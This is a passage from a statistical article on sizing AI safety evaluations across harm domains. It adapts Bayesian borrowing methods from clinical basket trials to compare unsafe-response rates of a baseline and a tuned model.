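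The fraud results then update this prior in the usual way. Precisions add, and the new mean is an average of the prior mean and fraud's own estimate, weighted by precision:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_q p_{qk}^2\,\xi_{qk}^2}+\frac{1}{s_k^2}$$

Fraud's own results have a precision of 3.3, and the borrowed evidence brings the total to 7.8. The posterior mean is 0.64, and the probability that the tuned model is safer rises from 0.90 to 0.96, which is enough to declare an improvement. Borrowing adds as much precision as testing each model on about 1,350 more fraud cases.

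The synthesis weights are relative and always sum to 1, even if every other domain is a poor match. An evaluator who set w to 0.9 for both phishing and weapons would give each a weight of 0.5, and only the large added variance would limit the borrowing. The weights also don't depend on how much data each domain has. If the evaluator replaced weapons with a second domain that was just like fraud (w = 0) but had only 200 cases per model, that domain would get the same weight as phishing, and the borrowed precision would be 2.3. Phishing alone would have provided 4.8, so the evaluator would do better to leave the small domain out.

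A more serious limitation is that the borrowed precision stays the same whatever the results are. If the tuned model had given 10 unsafe fraud responses, the same as the baseline, the fraud results alone would put the probability of improvement at 0.50. The prior, still centred on 0.60 with a precision of 4.5, would raise that probability to 0.81.

Earlier commensurate priors can also adjust to such a conflict. As *Combining nonexchangeable functional or survival data sources in oncology* (2015) explains, they pull one estimate strongly towards another when the evidence indicates a small gap, and have little influence otherwise. Zheng and Wason's original version adjusts too, because it calculates w from the results. The sample-size version fixes w in advance and uses a single normal distribution, so the evaluator can calculate the borrowed precision before running any cases.

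### Sharing effects or response rates

The evaluator could share each model's unsafe rate between domains instead of the effect of tuning. The baseline's rate in phishing would then inform the estimate of its rate in fraud, and likewise for the tuned model. The evaluator would calculate the effect in fraud from the two improved estimates.

Ouma, Grayling and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials*, compared sharing responses with sharing treatment effects in simulated trials with five subgroups and a continuous outcome. With 10 to 18 patients per subgroup, sharing responses usually did better. In one scenario, the treatment worked equally well in every subgroup and four subgroups had the same average control response. Sharing responses gave those four 2% to 15% more power than sharing effects. Sharing effects did better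 in some subgroups when the effects or the control responses varied, and had at least 13% more power in one subgroup when the true effects ranged from zero to very large. With 100 or more patients per subgroup, sharing effects did better in nearly all scenarios, but by less than 2%.

The choice can also change the result of a real analysis. Ouma and colleagues reanalysed a trial that compared two diets within three exercise groups, using pulse rate as the outcome. In the third group, the estimated difference between the diets was 23.6 with no borrowing, 27.5 with shared responses and 33.3 with shared effects. Borrowing raised the estimate even though the separate estimates for the other two groups were much lower, at 2.5 and 4.0. The likely reason is that the analysis without borrowing used a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, which had already pulled a large effect downwards.

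For most safety evaluations, sharing effects is a better starting point than sharing rates, because unsafe rates vary widely between domains. A baseline that fails on 8% of fraud cases and 0.2% of weapons cases has no common rate to share, but tuning might still halve the odds of failure in both. Sharing rates is more reasonable for domains with similar cases and baseline results, such as the same requests translated into two closely related languages.

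### Log-odds ratios or risk differences

An evaluator who shares effects still has to choose a scale. The main alternative to the log-odds ratio is the risk difference, which is the drop in the unsafe rate in percentage points. Two domains can be alike on one scale and very different on the other, as these calculations for baseline rates of 10% and 0.1% show:

| | Baseline 10% | Baseline 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
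| Same log-odds ratio (0.698) | falls to 5.24%, a drop of 4.76 points | falls to 0.05%, a drop of 0.05 points |
| Same risk difference (0.05 points) | falls to 9.95%, log-odds ratio 0.006 | falls to 0.05%, log-odds ratio 0.694 |

In the top row, the risk differences vary by a factor of about 95. In the bottom row, tuning halves the unsafe rate in one domain and has almost no effect in the other. An unsafe rate that starts at 0.1% cannot fall by 4.76 points.

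Zhou and Ji discuss a similar problem in cancer trials. A cancer that responds poorly to standard care is likely to respond poorly to a new drug too, so it may be implausible to assume similar response rates across cancers with different reference rates. They describe a model that instead shares information about the increase over the reference rate, measured on the log-odds scale. They also describe a looser option that shares only whether the drug works in each subgroup, not how large the effect is. In a safety evaluation, the looser option would mean assuming that an improvement in one domain makes an improvement in another more likely, without assuming anything about its size.

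The right scale depends on how tuning works. If tuning makes the model more likely to refuse, and the odds of a harmful answer fall by a similar factor in every domain, the log-odds ratios will be similar across domains. If tuning instead fixes one weakness, such as a trick phrase that added half a percentage point to the failure rate in every domain, the risk differences will be similar but the log-odds ratios will not.

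The log-odds scale also gives domains with high failure rates a lot of influence. In the top row of the table, 1,000 cases per model provide a precision of 32 in the 10% domain but only 0.33 in the 0.1% domain. Without borrowing, the evaluator would need about 38,500 cases per model in the 0.1% domain to reach a verdict. If the evaluator sets w to 0, the results from the 10% domain replace about 34,000 of those cases. This greatly reduces the testing needed if the domains really are alike, but if they are not, a verdict about a rare and possibly very serious harm will depend almost entirely on results for a common one.

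Sharing risk differences does not reduce the number of cases needed by a comparable amount. With 1,000 cases per model, the standard error of the drop in the 10% domain is about 1.2 percentage points, far too large to help estimate a drop of 0.05 points. An evaluator who wants to know how many harmful responses were prevented can still share log-odds ratios, then use each domain's baseline rate to convert the result into percentage points.

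### Models that let the results decide how much to share

This pairwise model has four main alternatives. In all of them, the results help determine how much the domains share, which gives some protection if the evaluator's expectations are wrong. But the evaluator cannot calculate the borrowed precision in advance, and usually has to find the number of cases by simulation.

The simplest model is the exchangeable hierarchical model, the kind used in the imatinib trial. Here, it treats the domains' effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It assumes that the evaluator has no reason beforehand to expect a larger effect in one domain than in another, or to think that fraud is closer to phishing than to weapons. The model estimates σ² from the results, and a small value pulls all the effect estimates strongly towards μ. With few domains, the estimate of σ² depends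 heavily on its prior. Zhou and Ji warn that the commonly used inverse-gamma prior, even when meant to be uninformative, can make σ² too small and so cause too much borrowing. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) found that the plain hierarchical model performed poorly for the same reason in simulations where the treatment effects varied considerably.

In the EXNEX (exchangeable–nonexchangeable) model, each domain's effect comes either from the common distribution or from a separate, usually wide, prior of its own. The evaluator gives the two options starting probabilities, often 50% each, and updates them with the results, so a domain with an extreme effect borrows little. Two unusual domains that resemble each other cannot share evidence through their separate priors unless the evaluator adds a second common distribution. *Response rate estimation in single-stage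 basket trials* (2025) compared several methods for trials with no control arm and no prior information about which subgroups were similar, and found EXNEX more consistent than the others. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds an intermediate option for dose-finding trials, in which subgroups share the shape of the dose-response curve but keep separate baseline levels. This is close to sharing the effect of tuning across domains while estimating each domain's unsafe rate separately.

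Bayesian model averaging averages estimates over every possible way of sorting the domains into groups, weighting each grouping by its probability given the results. Under each grouping, domains in the same group have exactly the same effect, and domains in different groups share no evidence. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) recommends this approach when several assumptions about sharing are plausible and there is no strong reason to pick one. The approach allows any pattern of similarity, but exact equality is a strong assumption for domains as different as fraud and self-harm. The number of possible groupings also grows quickly, from 5 for three domains to 15 for four and 115,975 for ten. The results also depend on the starting probabilities. With four domains, treating all groupings as equally likely gives complete pooling a starting probability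 of 7%. Liu, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian local exchangeability design for phase II basket trials*, also tried more cautious starting probabilities of 1% for complete pooling and 16% for complete separation.

Similarity-weighted beta-binomial sharing uses the same groupings but works directly with counts. The similarity of two domains is the total probability, given the results, of all the groupings that put them together. Each domain adds the other domains' counts to its own, multiplied by their similarity. If phishing has a similarity of 0.5 with fraud, a model's 8 unsafe responses in 1,000 phishing cases add 4 unsafe responses in 500 cases to the fraud counts. The method shares response rates rather than effects, so an evaluator would have to apply it to the baseline and the tuned model separately. It also assumes that some domains have the same unsafe rate. Liu and colleagues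 argue that it can borrow too much, because similarities between pairs don't capture the uncertainty of borrowing from several domains at once. In their version, a domain borrows only from the others in its group under the most probable grouping, and their counts are multiplied by the probability of that grouping. If the most probable grouping puts fraud and phishing together but has a probability of only 0.4, fraud borrows 40% of the phishing counts.

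## Solving for the budgets of all domains together

The fraud calculation used phishing and weapons results that the evaluator already had. At the planning stage no domain has any results, and each domain's results will later inform the estimates for similar domains. So the number of fraud cases the evaluator needs depends on the number of phishing cases, and vice versa.

Sizing the domains one at a time doesn't work. Suppose seven domains have the rates of the running example and are all judged alike (w = 0), and the evaluator starts from the 3,828 cases per model that each would need alone. Each domain could then borrow a precision of 44 from the other six. A verdict requires only 12.7, so each domain apparently needs no cases of its own. But if the evaluator tests none of them, there is nothing to borrow, and each domain needs about 3,810 cases again.

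### The simultaneous equations

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by writing one condition for each domain and solving them all at once. For safe and unsafe responses, the condition for domain k is

$$\frac{n_k}{c_k}+\frac{1}{\sum_{q\neq k}p_{qk}^2\left(s_q^2+v_{qk}\right)}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\delta}\right)^2$$

$$s_q^2=\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}+\frac{n_q}{c_q}\right)^{-1}$$

Here n_k is the number of cases per model in domain k, and c_k is the number that gives a precision of 1, which is 302 in the running example. The first term is the domain's own evidence, and the second is the evidence it borrows from other domains. The second term depends on every other domain's size, n_q, through s_q². With K domains, there are K of these inequalities and K unknown sizes. Each domain can also have its own target effect δ.

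Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction, finds the smallest sizes that just satisfy all K conditions. The evaluator guesses a size for every domain, then calculates how far each domain's precision is from the required value and how much one extra case in any domain would change each of those gaps. Solving the resulting K linear equations gives a correction to every size. The evaluator applies the corrections and repeats these calculations until the sizes stop changing.

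With seven identical domains, all the sizes are equal and the system shrinks to one equation:

$$\frac{n}{302}+\frac{6}{s^2+v}=12.7$$

For w = 0, a first guess of 1,000 cases leads to 574, then to 596.5, and the answer barely changes after that. A first guess of 3,828 overshoots to a negative number of cases before it recovers, so the starting point matters.

If the domains have the same target effect and pairwise weights, the equations give them all the same precision, even if their unsafe rates differ. Each domain's rates then determine how many cases it needs to reach that precision. At w = 0, a domain with a baseline rate of 10% would need about 62 cases per model, and one with a baseline rate of 0.1% would need about 5,950.

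### What the published examples save

Zheng and colleagues' first example is OACS, a placebo-controlled trial of obeticholic acid for cognitive problems. Its three subgroups are patients with a stable form of a chronic liver disease, patients newly diagnosed with that disease, and patients with Parkinson's disease. Sized separately, the subgroups need 39.8, 24.8 and 24.8 patients, almost exactly the 40, 25 and 25 that the trial planned. With borrowing between subgroups, they need 33.3, 11.8 and 18.2, which reduces the total by 29%.

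The discrepancy weights in that example were 0.239 between the two liver subgroups, 0.145 between the newly diagnosed patients and the Parkinson's patients, and 0.417 between the other liver subgroup and the Parkinson's patients. The newly diagnosed subgroup saves the most because it is fairly close to both of the others. The Parkinson's subgroup gets about 96% of its combined prior from the newly diagnosed subgroup, which now has only 12 patients. These weights are purely illustrative.

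A second example is based on SUMMIT, a trial of the cancer drug neratinib. The original trial had no control group, so Zheng and colleagues consider a hypothetical randomised successor with seven cancer types. The outcome is the change in tumour volume, and the target is a 40-point reduction. Borrowing cuts the total only from 178.2 patients to 168.4. They attribute the small saving to most of the weights being above 0.30. Thirteen of the 21 pairs did have weights above 0.30, but six had weights of 0.125 or less, and even the closest pair, with a weight of 0.037, saved fewer than two patients in each subgroup.

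The scale of the outcome explains much of the difference between the two trials. With a weight of 0.145, one subgroup can add at most 0.61 to another's precision, whatever the outcome is. In the OACS trial, the newly diagnosed subgroup needs a total precision of 1.17, so 0.61 is about half of it. In the SUMMIT example, each subgroup needs 38.6, so 0.61 is less than 2%. In the running example, which needs 12.7, it is about 5%. An evaluator therefore can't expect weights like those in the OACS trial to produce the same savings elsewhere.

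### Error rates when the weights are right

Zheng and colleagues then simulated six versions of the seven-subgroup trial, with 100,000 replicates of each.

| Scenario | Patients without borrowing | Patients with borrowing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effects as in SUMMIT, from strong benefit to harm | 178.2 | 168.4 | 5% |
| 2. Moderate benefit everywhere, unequal variances | 178.2 | 152.9 | 14% |
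| 3. Same benefits as in 2, equal variances | 324.8 | 188.7 | 42% |
| 4. Exactly the target effect everywhere | 324.8 | 62.3 | 81% |
| 5. Benefit in three subgroups, none in four | 178.2 | 157.0 | 12% |
| 6. No effect anywhere | 324.8 | 62.3 | 81% |

With borrowing, every simulated subgroup reached one of the two verdicts, as the formula is meant to guarantee. In scenario 4, the drug was correctly found effective in about 82.1% of subgroups. In scenario 6, it was wrongly found effective in about 3.7%, and in scenario 5 that error rate was below 5% in each of the four subgroups where the drug did nothing.

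The paper attributes the small departures from 80% and 5% to simulation randomness. But with 100,000 replicates, chance would move these figures by only about 0.1 percentage points. The departures more likely arose because the model allows for some difference between subgroups even at w = 0, while the simulated subgroups had none. The estimates therefore varied less than the model assumed, and both error rates were slightly lower than planned.

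Borrowing also makes false positives tend to occur together, because the subgroups share most of their evidence. In scenario 6, the chance of at least one false positive among the seven subgroups was 5.4% with borrowing, against 34.6% without borrowing in the same small trial. With borrowing, the error rate in each subgroup was still about 3.7%, so trials with any false positive must have had nearly five of them on average. An evaluator who finds improvement in all seven domains therefore does not have seven independent confirmations.

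These results are also a best case. The paper calculated the weights from the same means and variances that generated the simulated patients, so the planners in effect knew the true values. In a smaller test with wrong weights, many trials ended without a verdict. The precision could also be guaranteed in advance because the outcome was continuous with a known variance, an advantage that a safety evaluation doesn't have.

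### Seven domains in the running example

The table below gives the solution for seven domains with unsafe rates of 1% and 0.5%, when every pair has the same discrepancy weight.

| w | Cases per model in each domain | Graded responses in total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | about 3,830 | 53,600 | – |
| 1 | about 3,670 | 51,400 | 4% |
| 0.3 | about 3,300 | 46,200 | 14% |
| 0.1 | about 2,410 | 33,800 | 37% |
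| 0.05 | about 1,560 | 21,800 | 59% |
| 0 | about 600 | 8,400 | 84% |

Nearly all of the saving comes when w is close to 0. Lowering w from 1 to 0.3 saves about 370 cases per model in each domain, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 saves about 1,800. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with two subgroups, where sample sizes were much more sensitive to the weight below 0.3 than above it. Whitehead and colleagues, who studied borrowing from earlier trials, saw almost no change in the borrowed precision once the weight passed about 0.2.

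So the evaluator has to be very sure of the weights in the range where they matter most. Few people could say whether two harm categories deserve a weight of 0 or 0.05, but 0.05 requires 2.6 times as many cases. If the evaluator can say only that the categories are probably similar, with a weight of perhaps 0.2, borrowing saves about 20%. Giving both models the same cases could easily save more.

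Even w = 1, which is supposed to mean the domains are unrelated, saves 160 cases per model because the formula adds tiny contributions from the other six domains.

At w = 0, each domain's own 600 cases provide a precision of only 2.0 and the other domains provide 10.7, so about 84% of the evidence for each verdict comes from other domains. If the other six domains show exactly the target effect, and the two models give equal numbers of unsafe responses in the seventh, the posterior probability of improvement in the seventh is still about 0.98. This is reasonable if the seven domains really are alike, because an even split among a handful of unsafe responses is probably due to chance. But it also means that 600 cases in one domain can do little to outweigh the evidence from the other six.

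### When there are too few unsafe responses

At a baseline rate of 1%, with 600 cases per model, the evaluator can expect about six unsafe responses from the baseline and three from the tuned model. The 62 cases at a baseline rate of 10% and the 5,950 cases at 0.1% produce about the same counts.

The normal approximation works poorly with counts this small. There is about a 5% chance that the tuned model gives no unsafe responses in a particular domain, which makes that domain's log-odds ratio undefined, and about a 30% chance that this happens in at least one of the seven domains. Even no unsafe responses in 600 cases would show only that the rate is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence, by the exact interval that Kaur recommends for such results.

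Adding half a response to each count gives a finite but unreliable estimate. If the baseline produces six unsafe responses and the tuned model none, the adjusted log-odds ratio is 2.6, nearly four times the true value. Its precision is 0.46, less than a quarter of what the plan assumed, even though zero unsafe responses is the best possible result for the tuned model.

Borrowing then spreads the problem to the other domains, because the domain with the zero still supplies a sixth of each one's prior. If the other domains are exactly on target, this one zero raises the average effect they borrow (from 0.70 to 1.01), so a single lucky run makes tuning look better in every domain. It also cuts the borrowed precision from 10.7 to 7.2, which leaves every domain with less precision than the verdict rule requires.

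An exact calculation handles zeros without any repair. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend giving each model's rate a uniform prior, so that its posterior is a Beta distribution that depends only on the counts. The evaluator draws random values from both posteriors and calculates the odds ratio for each pair of draws. For a single domain with 600 cases per model and no borrowing, the two methods give these probabilities that the tuned model is safer:

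| Unsafe responses (baseline, tuned) | Normal approximation | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 6, 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 6, 0 | 0.96, after adding half | 0.99 |

The approximation is good for the expected result and gets worse as the counts become more lopsided. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated evaluations of one model. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but at an unsafe rate of 1%, even 600 cases contain very little information, so their rule of thumb of a few hundred data points is too low here. The uniform prior also distorts the estimate at such low rates. It adds one unsafe response to each model's count, which turns six against three into seven against four and lowers the estimated odds ratio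 from 2.0 to about 1.8.

Fisher's exact test, the traditional method for small counts, also works when some counts are zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals for the odds ratio are too wide in small samples. The test also cannot use evidence borrowed from other domains, and the odds ratio usually reported with it is too high on average. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, drew repeated samples of 100 people from a population with an odds ratio of 3.36 and got a mean estimate of 3.76.

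Simple odds ratios have the same upward bias. In the running example with 600 cases, they average about 2.6 when the true value is 2.0, even after leaving out the zeros. The bias almost disappears on the log scale, where the average is 0.70 and the true value is 0.69. This is a reason to share log-odds ratios and to be careful when converting the result back. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) reviews several corrections for sparse data and reports that most epidemiological studies have ignored the problem.

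For planning, the evaluator needs error rates for the whole set of domains. With few domains, a computer can list every possible result. Baumann (2024), in *baskexact*, provides software that does this for two other borrowing methods, but only for trials with no control group, equal subgroup sizes and at most five subgroups. Five subgroups of 20 patients have about 4 million possible results. Seven domains with two models have about 3 × 10¹⁸, even if no count exceeds 20, so the evaluator has to simulate instead:

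1. Start from the sizes that the equations give.
2. Draw random counts of unsafe responses for both models in every domain, first with the target effect everywhere and then with no effect.
3. Analyse each set of counts with a model that uses the binomial distribution directly, gives every domain its own baseline rate and applies the commensurate prior to the log-odds ratio.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record how often each domain gets each verdict.
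5. Increase the sizes until at least 80% of real improvements are detected and no more than 5% of the domains without an effect get a false improvement verdict.

With 10,000 simulated evaluations, an estimated error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The third step usually needs software that samples from the posterior. Repeating this sampling thousands of times is slow, but it takes few resources compared with grading thousands of responses.

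A simpler precaution is to set a minimum size, such as 1,000 cases per model. This lowers the chance of a zero in at least one of the seven domains from 30% to about 5%, and the evaluator still saves about 74% compared with no borrowing. At w = 0.05 or higher, the equations already require more cases than this. A minimum matters more with pairing, which reduces the sizes further. If the baseline fails every case that the tuned model fails, the equations at w = 0 give only about 200 shared cases per domain, with two expected unsafe responses from the baseline and one from the tuned model.

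## Setting the similarity weights

In the running example with seven domains, the number of cases per model ranges from about 600 to about 3,670 depending only on the discrepancy weight w, which the evaluator chooses before testing. Zheng and colleagues recommend basing the weights on a pilot study or related earlier results, or on an expert's judgement if neither is available. An evaluator could run a small pilot in each domain, look at results for earlier versions of the model, or ask people who know the harm categories or languages. Pilots are a poor source, though, and experts can easily misunderstand what a weight means.

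### Measuring the distance between two domains

To turn data into weights, Zheng and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 for identical distributions and close to 1 for distributions that barely overlap, so it can serve directly as w. For two normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_k, let D be the difference between their means and S the sum of their variances. The distance is then

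$$w_{qk}=\sqrt{1-AB},\qquad A=\left(\frac{2\,\sigma_k\,\sigma_q}{S}\right)^{1/2},\qquad B=e^{-D^2/(4S)}$$

A is 1 when the two distributions have the same spread, and B is 1 when they have the same mean. Both get smaller as the distributions differ more.

In an example based on the SUMMIT trial, tumours of the first cancer type shrank by 48.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 58.7 points. Tumours of the second type grew by 22.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. These figures give A = 0.935 and B = 0.759. Their product is 0.709, so w is the square root of 1 − 0.709, or 0.54.

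These distributions describe the patients who received the drug, not the effect of the drug. The example can use them because it assumes an average change of zero in every control group, which makes the treated patients' average equal to the effect. In a safety evaluation the baselines differ, and an evaluator who compared only the tuned model's responses could get badly wrong weights:

- Suppose the tuned model is unsafe on 0.5% of cases in two domains, but the baseline was unsafe on 1% in one and 0.5% in the other. The distance is 0, although tuning halved the unsafe rate in the first domain and did nothing in the second.
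- Suppose both baselines were unsafe on 1% of cases, and tuning lowered the rate to 0.5% in one domain and left it at 1% in the other. The distance is only 0.02, because nearly all responses are safe in both domains.
- Suppose tuning cut the rate from 10% to 5.2% in one domain and from 1% to 0.5% in the other. The safety effects are the same, but the distance is 0.11. In the seven-domain example, a weight of 0.11 saves about a third of the cases, compared with 84% at a weight of 0.

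The distance should therefore be measured between safety effects. For outcomes with two possible values, the supplement to the 2022 paper suggests using the approximate normal distributions of the log-odds ratios. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* also compares distributions of effects, and prefers the Hellinger distance because it is the same in both directions and does not change if the effect is written as an odds ratio rather than a log-odds ratio.

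### Why a pilot rarely settles the weight

The problem with distances between estimated effects is that they depend on how many cases produced the estimates, even when the true difference between the domains stays the same. For example, tuning might halve the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% in one domain and have no effect in another. If both estimates are exactly right, the distance is 0.35 with 500 cases per model in each domain, 0.47 with 1,000 and 0.84 with 5,000. It grows because more cases make the distributions of the two estimated effects narrower, so they overlap less.

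Unequal numbers of cases can also make similar domains look different. If two domains have the same rates and the same estimated effect, but one has 1,000 cases per model and the other has 10,000, the distance between them is 0.49. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) gives an example from medicine. An earlier trial in adults had an incidence rate very close to the one expected in the new trial, but it got the lowest similarity score of the earlier studies because its 3,443 participants made its estimate much more precise.

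Even when two domains are identical and their pilots are equally large, the weight is rarely low. Under the normal approximation, the distance is above 0.33 half the time and below 0.05 only about 8% of the time. Larger pilots don't help, because they narrow the distributions at the same rate as they bring the two estimates closer together.

An evaluator can avoid this by estimating the gap between the two safety effects and converting it directly into the added variance v. But a weight of 0 assumes that the gap has a variance of only 0.057, and a pilot would need about 10,700 cases per model in each domain to measure the gap that precisely. That is nearly three times as many as each domain needs for a verdict without borrowing.

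Earlier model versions are more useful because the evaluator already has the results. If developers have tuned several versions in a similar way and tested them in the same domains, each round gives another estimate of the gap. The average squared gap, minus the part due to sampling error, estimates v. With 1,000 cases per model in each domain, sampling error adds 0.60 to each round's squared gap on average, as much as the whole added variance at w = 0.05. After ten rounds, the estimate of v would still have a standard error of about 0.3 if the domains were alike. That is precise enough to detect large differences between domains, but not to choose confidently between weights of 0 and 0.05. Earlier rounds are also a poor guide if the developers have since changed how they tune the model. Whether effects on real models tend to be similar across domains is a separate question.

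### A weight of 0.5 does not keep half the information

Whitehead and colleagues, in a critique first released in 2024, showed that even carefully chosen weights behave strangely. With two or more sources, more doubt about a source can lead to more borrowed information.

The fraud example shows the problem. Fraud borrows from phishing with a weight of 0 and from weapons with a weight of 0.3, for a total borrowed precision of 4.5. The table below varies only the weight for weapons.

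| Weight for weapons | Original method | Precisions added | Precisions added, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With the original method, as the weight for weapons increases, the borrowed precision falls to 2.7 at 0.15 and then rises again. At 0.15, weapons has a much larger variance than phishing but still makes up 39% of the combined prior, so it dilutes the more precise evidence from phishing. At 0.5, weapons makes up less than 1% of the prior, and almost all the rest comes from phishing. An evaluator who became more sceptical about weapons and raised its weight from 0.15 to 0.5 would therefore borrow nearly twice as much information in total.

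The first part of Whitehead and colleagues' repair is to add the precisions of the separate priors instead of averaging the priors with synthesis weights:

$$\text{borrowed precision}=\sum_q \frac{1}{\xi_q^2}$$

Here ξ_q² is again the variance of the prior based on domain q. A higher weight now always reduces the borrowed precision, and a very imprecise source adds little instead of diluting the others. But the second column still drops steeply at first. Most of the precision that weapons can contribute is lost by a weight of 0.05, and an expert who chose 0.2 to express mild doubt would discard nearly all of it.

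The second part of the repair therefore rescales the weights. The statistician calculates the precision that a source would contribute at weights of 0 and 1, draws a straight line between them, and finds the original weight that gives the precision on that line. These steps reduce to

$$w'=\frac{w\,\xi_0^2}{w\,\xi_0^2+(1-w)\,\xi_1^2}$$

where ξ₀² and ξ₁² are the source's variances at weights of 0 and 1. If the expert gives weapons a weight of 0.5, the formula uses w′ = 0.023. The source then contributes a precision halfway between its maximum and its minimum, which is very nearly half the maximum.

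Whitehead and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical trial of exercise for people with Alzheimer's disease, which needs 338 patients without borrowing. An imagined expert gives seven earlier trials weights from 0.40 to 0.95. Adding precisions with the raw weights reduces the number of patients only to 332, while using rescaled weights reduces it to 176. To reach 176 with raw weights, the expert would have had to choose values between about 0.005 and 0.07, based on the paper's stated settings (the values printed in the paper are about ten times smaller).

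The Alzheimer's example also shows a weakness of the repair. The expert trusts one trial least, with a weight of 0.95, but that trial supplies about 40% of all the borrowed information. Its 30 patients had unusually similar scores, so its estimate is very precise, and even 5% of its information is a lot. The trial that the expert trusts most, with a weight of 0.40, supplies about 26%. This would probably surprise an expert who chose 0.95 to mean that the trial should be mostly ignored.

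### What "25% relevant" asks of an expert

Whitehead and colleagues suggest asking experts how relevant a source is and converting an answer of "25% relevant" into a weight of 0.75. If an expert gave that answer for every pair of the seven domains in the running example, each domain would need about 3,610 cases per model with the raw weights (a saving of 6%) and about 1,740 with the rescaled weights (a saving of 55%). The whole difference comes from rescaling, because adding precisions gives the same result as the original method when all the weights are equal.

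The phrase has at least two possible meanings: there is a 25% probability that the domains are alike, or the evaluator should use 25% of the information. In their abstracts, the 2024 version describes the weights as probabilities of relevance or irrelevance, while the published version by Whitehead and colleagues calls them percentages of information. In the published version's worked example, however, the expert still provides probabilities.

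The second meaning fits the rescaled formula, but how much similarity a given percentage of information implies depends on the number of cases in the other domain. Suppose an expert rates another domain as 50% relevant. If that domain has 500 cases per model, the rescaled weight allows the two odds ratios to differ by a factor of up to 4.8, with 95% probability. With 20,000 cases, the same rating allows a factor of up to 2.0. An expert on fraud has no reason to know how many phishing cases someone else plans to run.

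Experts may also judge the wrong kind of similarity. A specialist comparing phishing with fraud may consider how similar the requests are or how much harm they could do. A linguist may rate Spanish and Portuguese as close because they share grammar and vocabulary. The weights should reflect whether tuning changes the odds of an unsafe response by a similar factor in both domains, which depends on the model as much as on the subject.

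*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications and found no formal framework for using expert judgement in clinical trials, so medicine has no standard procedure to copy. It reports broad agreement that experts should be asked only about quantities they could observe. Experts are poor at stating standard deviations directly, and a discrepancy weight is even further from what they observe.

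An evaluator could ask about counts instead: "Both baselines gave 100 unsafe responses in 10,000 cases. Tuning cut this to 50 in phishing. What range would you expect in fraud?" An expert who is 95% sure of a range from 25 to 100 is allowing the odds ratios to differ by a factor of about 2. The evaluator can convert that factor into a raw weight, shown here with the resulting size for seven equally similar domains:

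| Odds ratios differ by a factor of up to | Raw weight | Cases per model in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | about 670 |
| 3 | 0.02 | about 950 |
| 5 | 0.06 | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 0.12 | about 2,620 |

Most plausible answers correspond to weights below about 0.1, and few experts would choose weights that small unprompted. Asking about counts also makes contradictions easier to spot. If fraud and phishing have a weight of 0, and so do phishing and online scams, then fraud and scams cannot have a raw weight above about 0.016, because two small gaps cannot add up to a large one. Experts who rate each pair separately could easily break this rule.

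Another option is to express borrowing as a number of cases. *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior* (2023) measures how many patients a subgroup effectively borrows relative to its own size, and suggests starting with a limit of one borrowed patient per actual patient. With that limit, each domain in the running example would need at least about 1,910 cases per model, half of what it needs alone.

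Morgan and colleagues also describe practical lessons that apply easily here. Interviews tend to be more reliable than questionnaires experts complete alone, because people often answer on the wrong scale. Common protocols recommend four to ten experts. A group discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but a confident member may dominate it, so it makes sense to collect individual answers first. Some studies test experts with "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know. Good seed questions are hard to find for rare diseases, but an evaluator with results from earlier model versions could ask experts to predict the gaps in those results and check whose ranges contain the true values.

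### Fixing the weights before calculating the budget

Zheng and colleagues caution that the weights should reflect how different the subgroups are, not a wish for the smallest possible trial. A slightly lower weight can save thousands of graded responses and is hard to prove wrong, so a team that sees the totals before choosing the weights can easily talk itself into the smaller total.

Choosing a weight to save money also makes it more likely that a domain where tuning failed will be wrongly judged to have improved. Raising the weight after testing would not fix this. In one of Zheng and colleagues' simulations, which sized a trial with w = 0, about 24% of the subgroups ended without a verdict when the analysis used w = 0.1, and about 33% when it used w = 0.5.

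The evaluator should therefore record each weight and the reason for it before anyone runs the sample-size formula. Ideally, someone who doesn't control the budget should choose the weights. If the required number of cases is too high, the evaluator can raise the target effect, lower the probability thresholds or test fewer domains. These changes also have drawbacks, but readers of the results can see the changes and disagree with them.

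An evaluator who fixes the weights in advance can still adjust them in response to the data if the rule for adjusting them is also fixed in advance. *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing* (2026) uses a formula that reduces borrowing as the observed discrepancy grows. The designers set its parameters before the trial by choosing how much to borrow at two reference discrepancies, allowing only choices that keep the false-positive rate below a limit. Re-estimating weights partway through a safety evaluation would need a similar rule.

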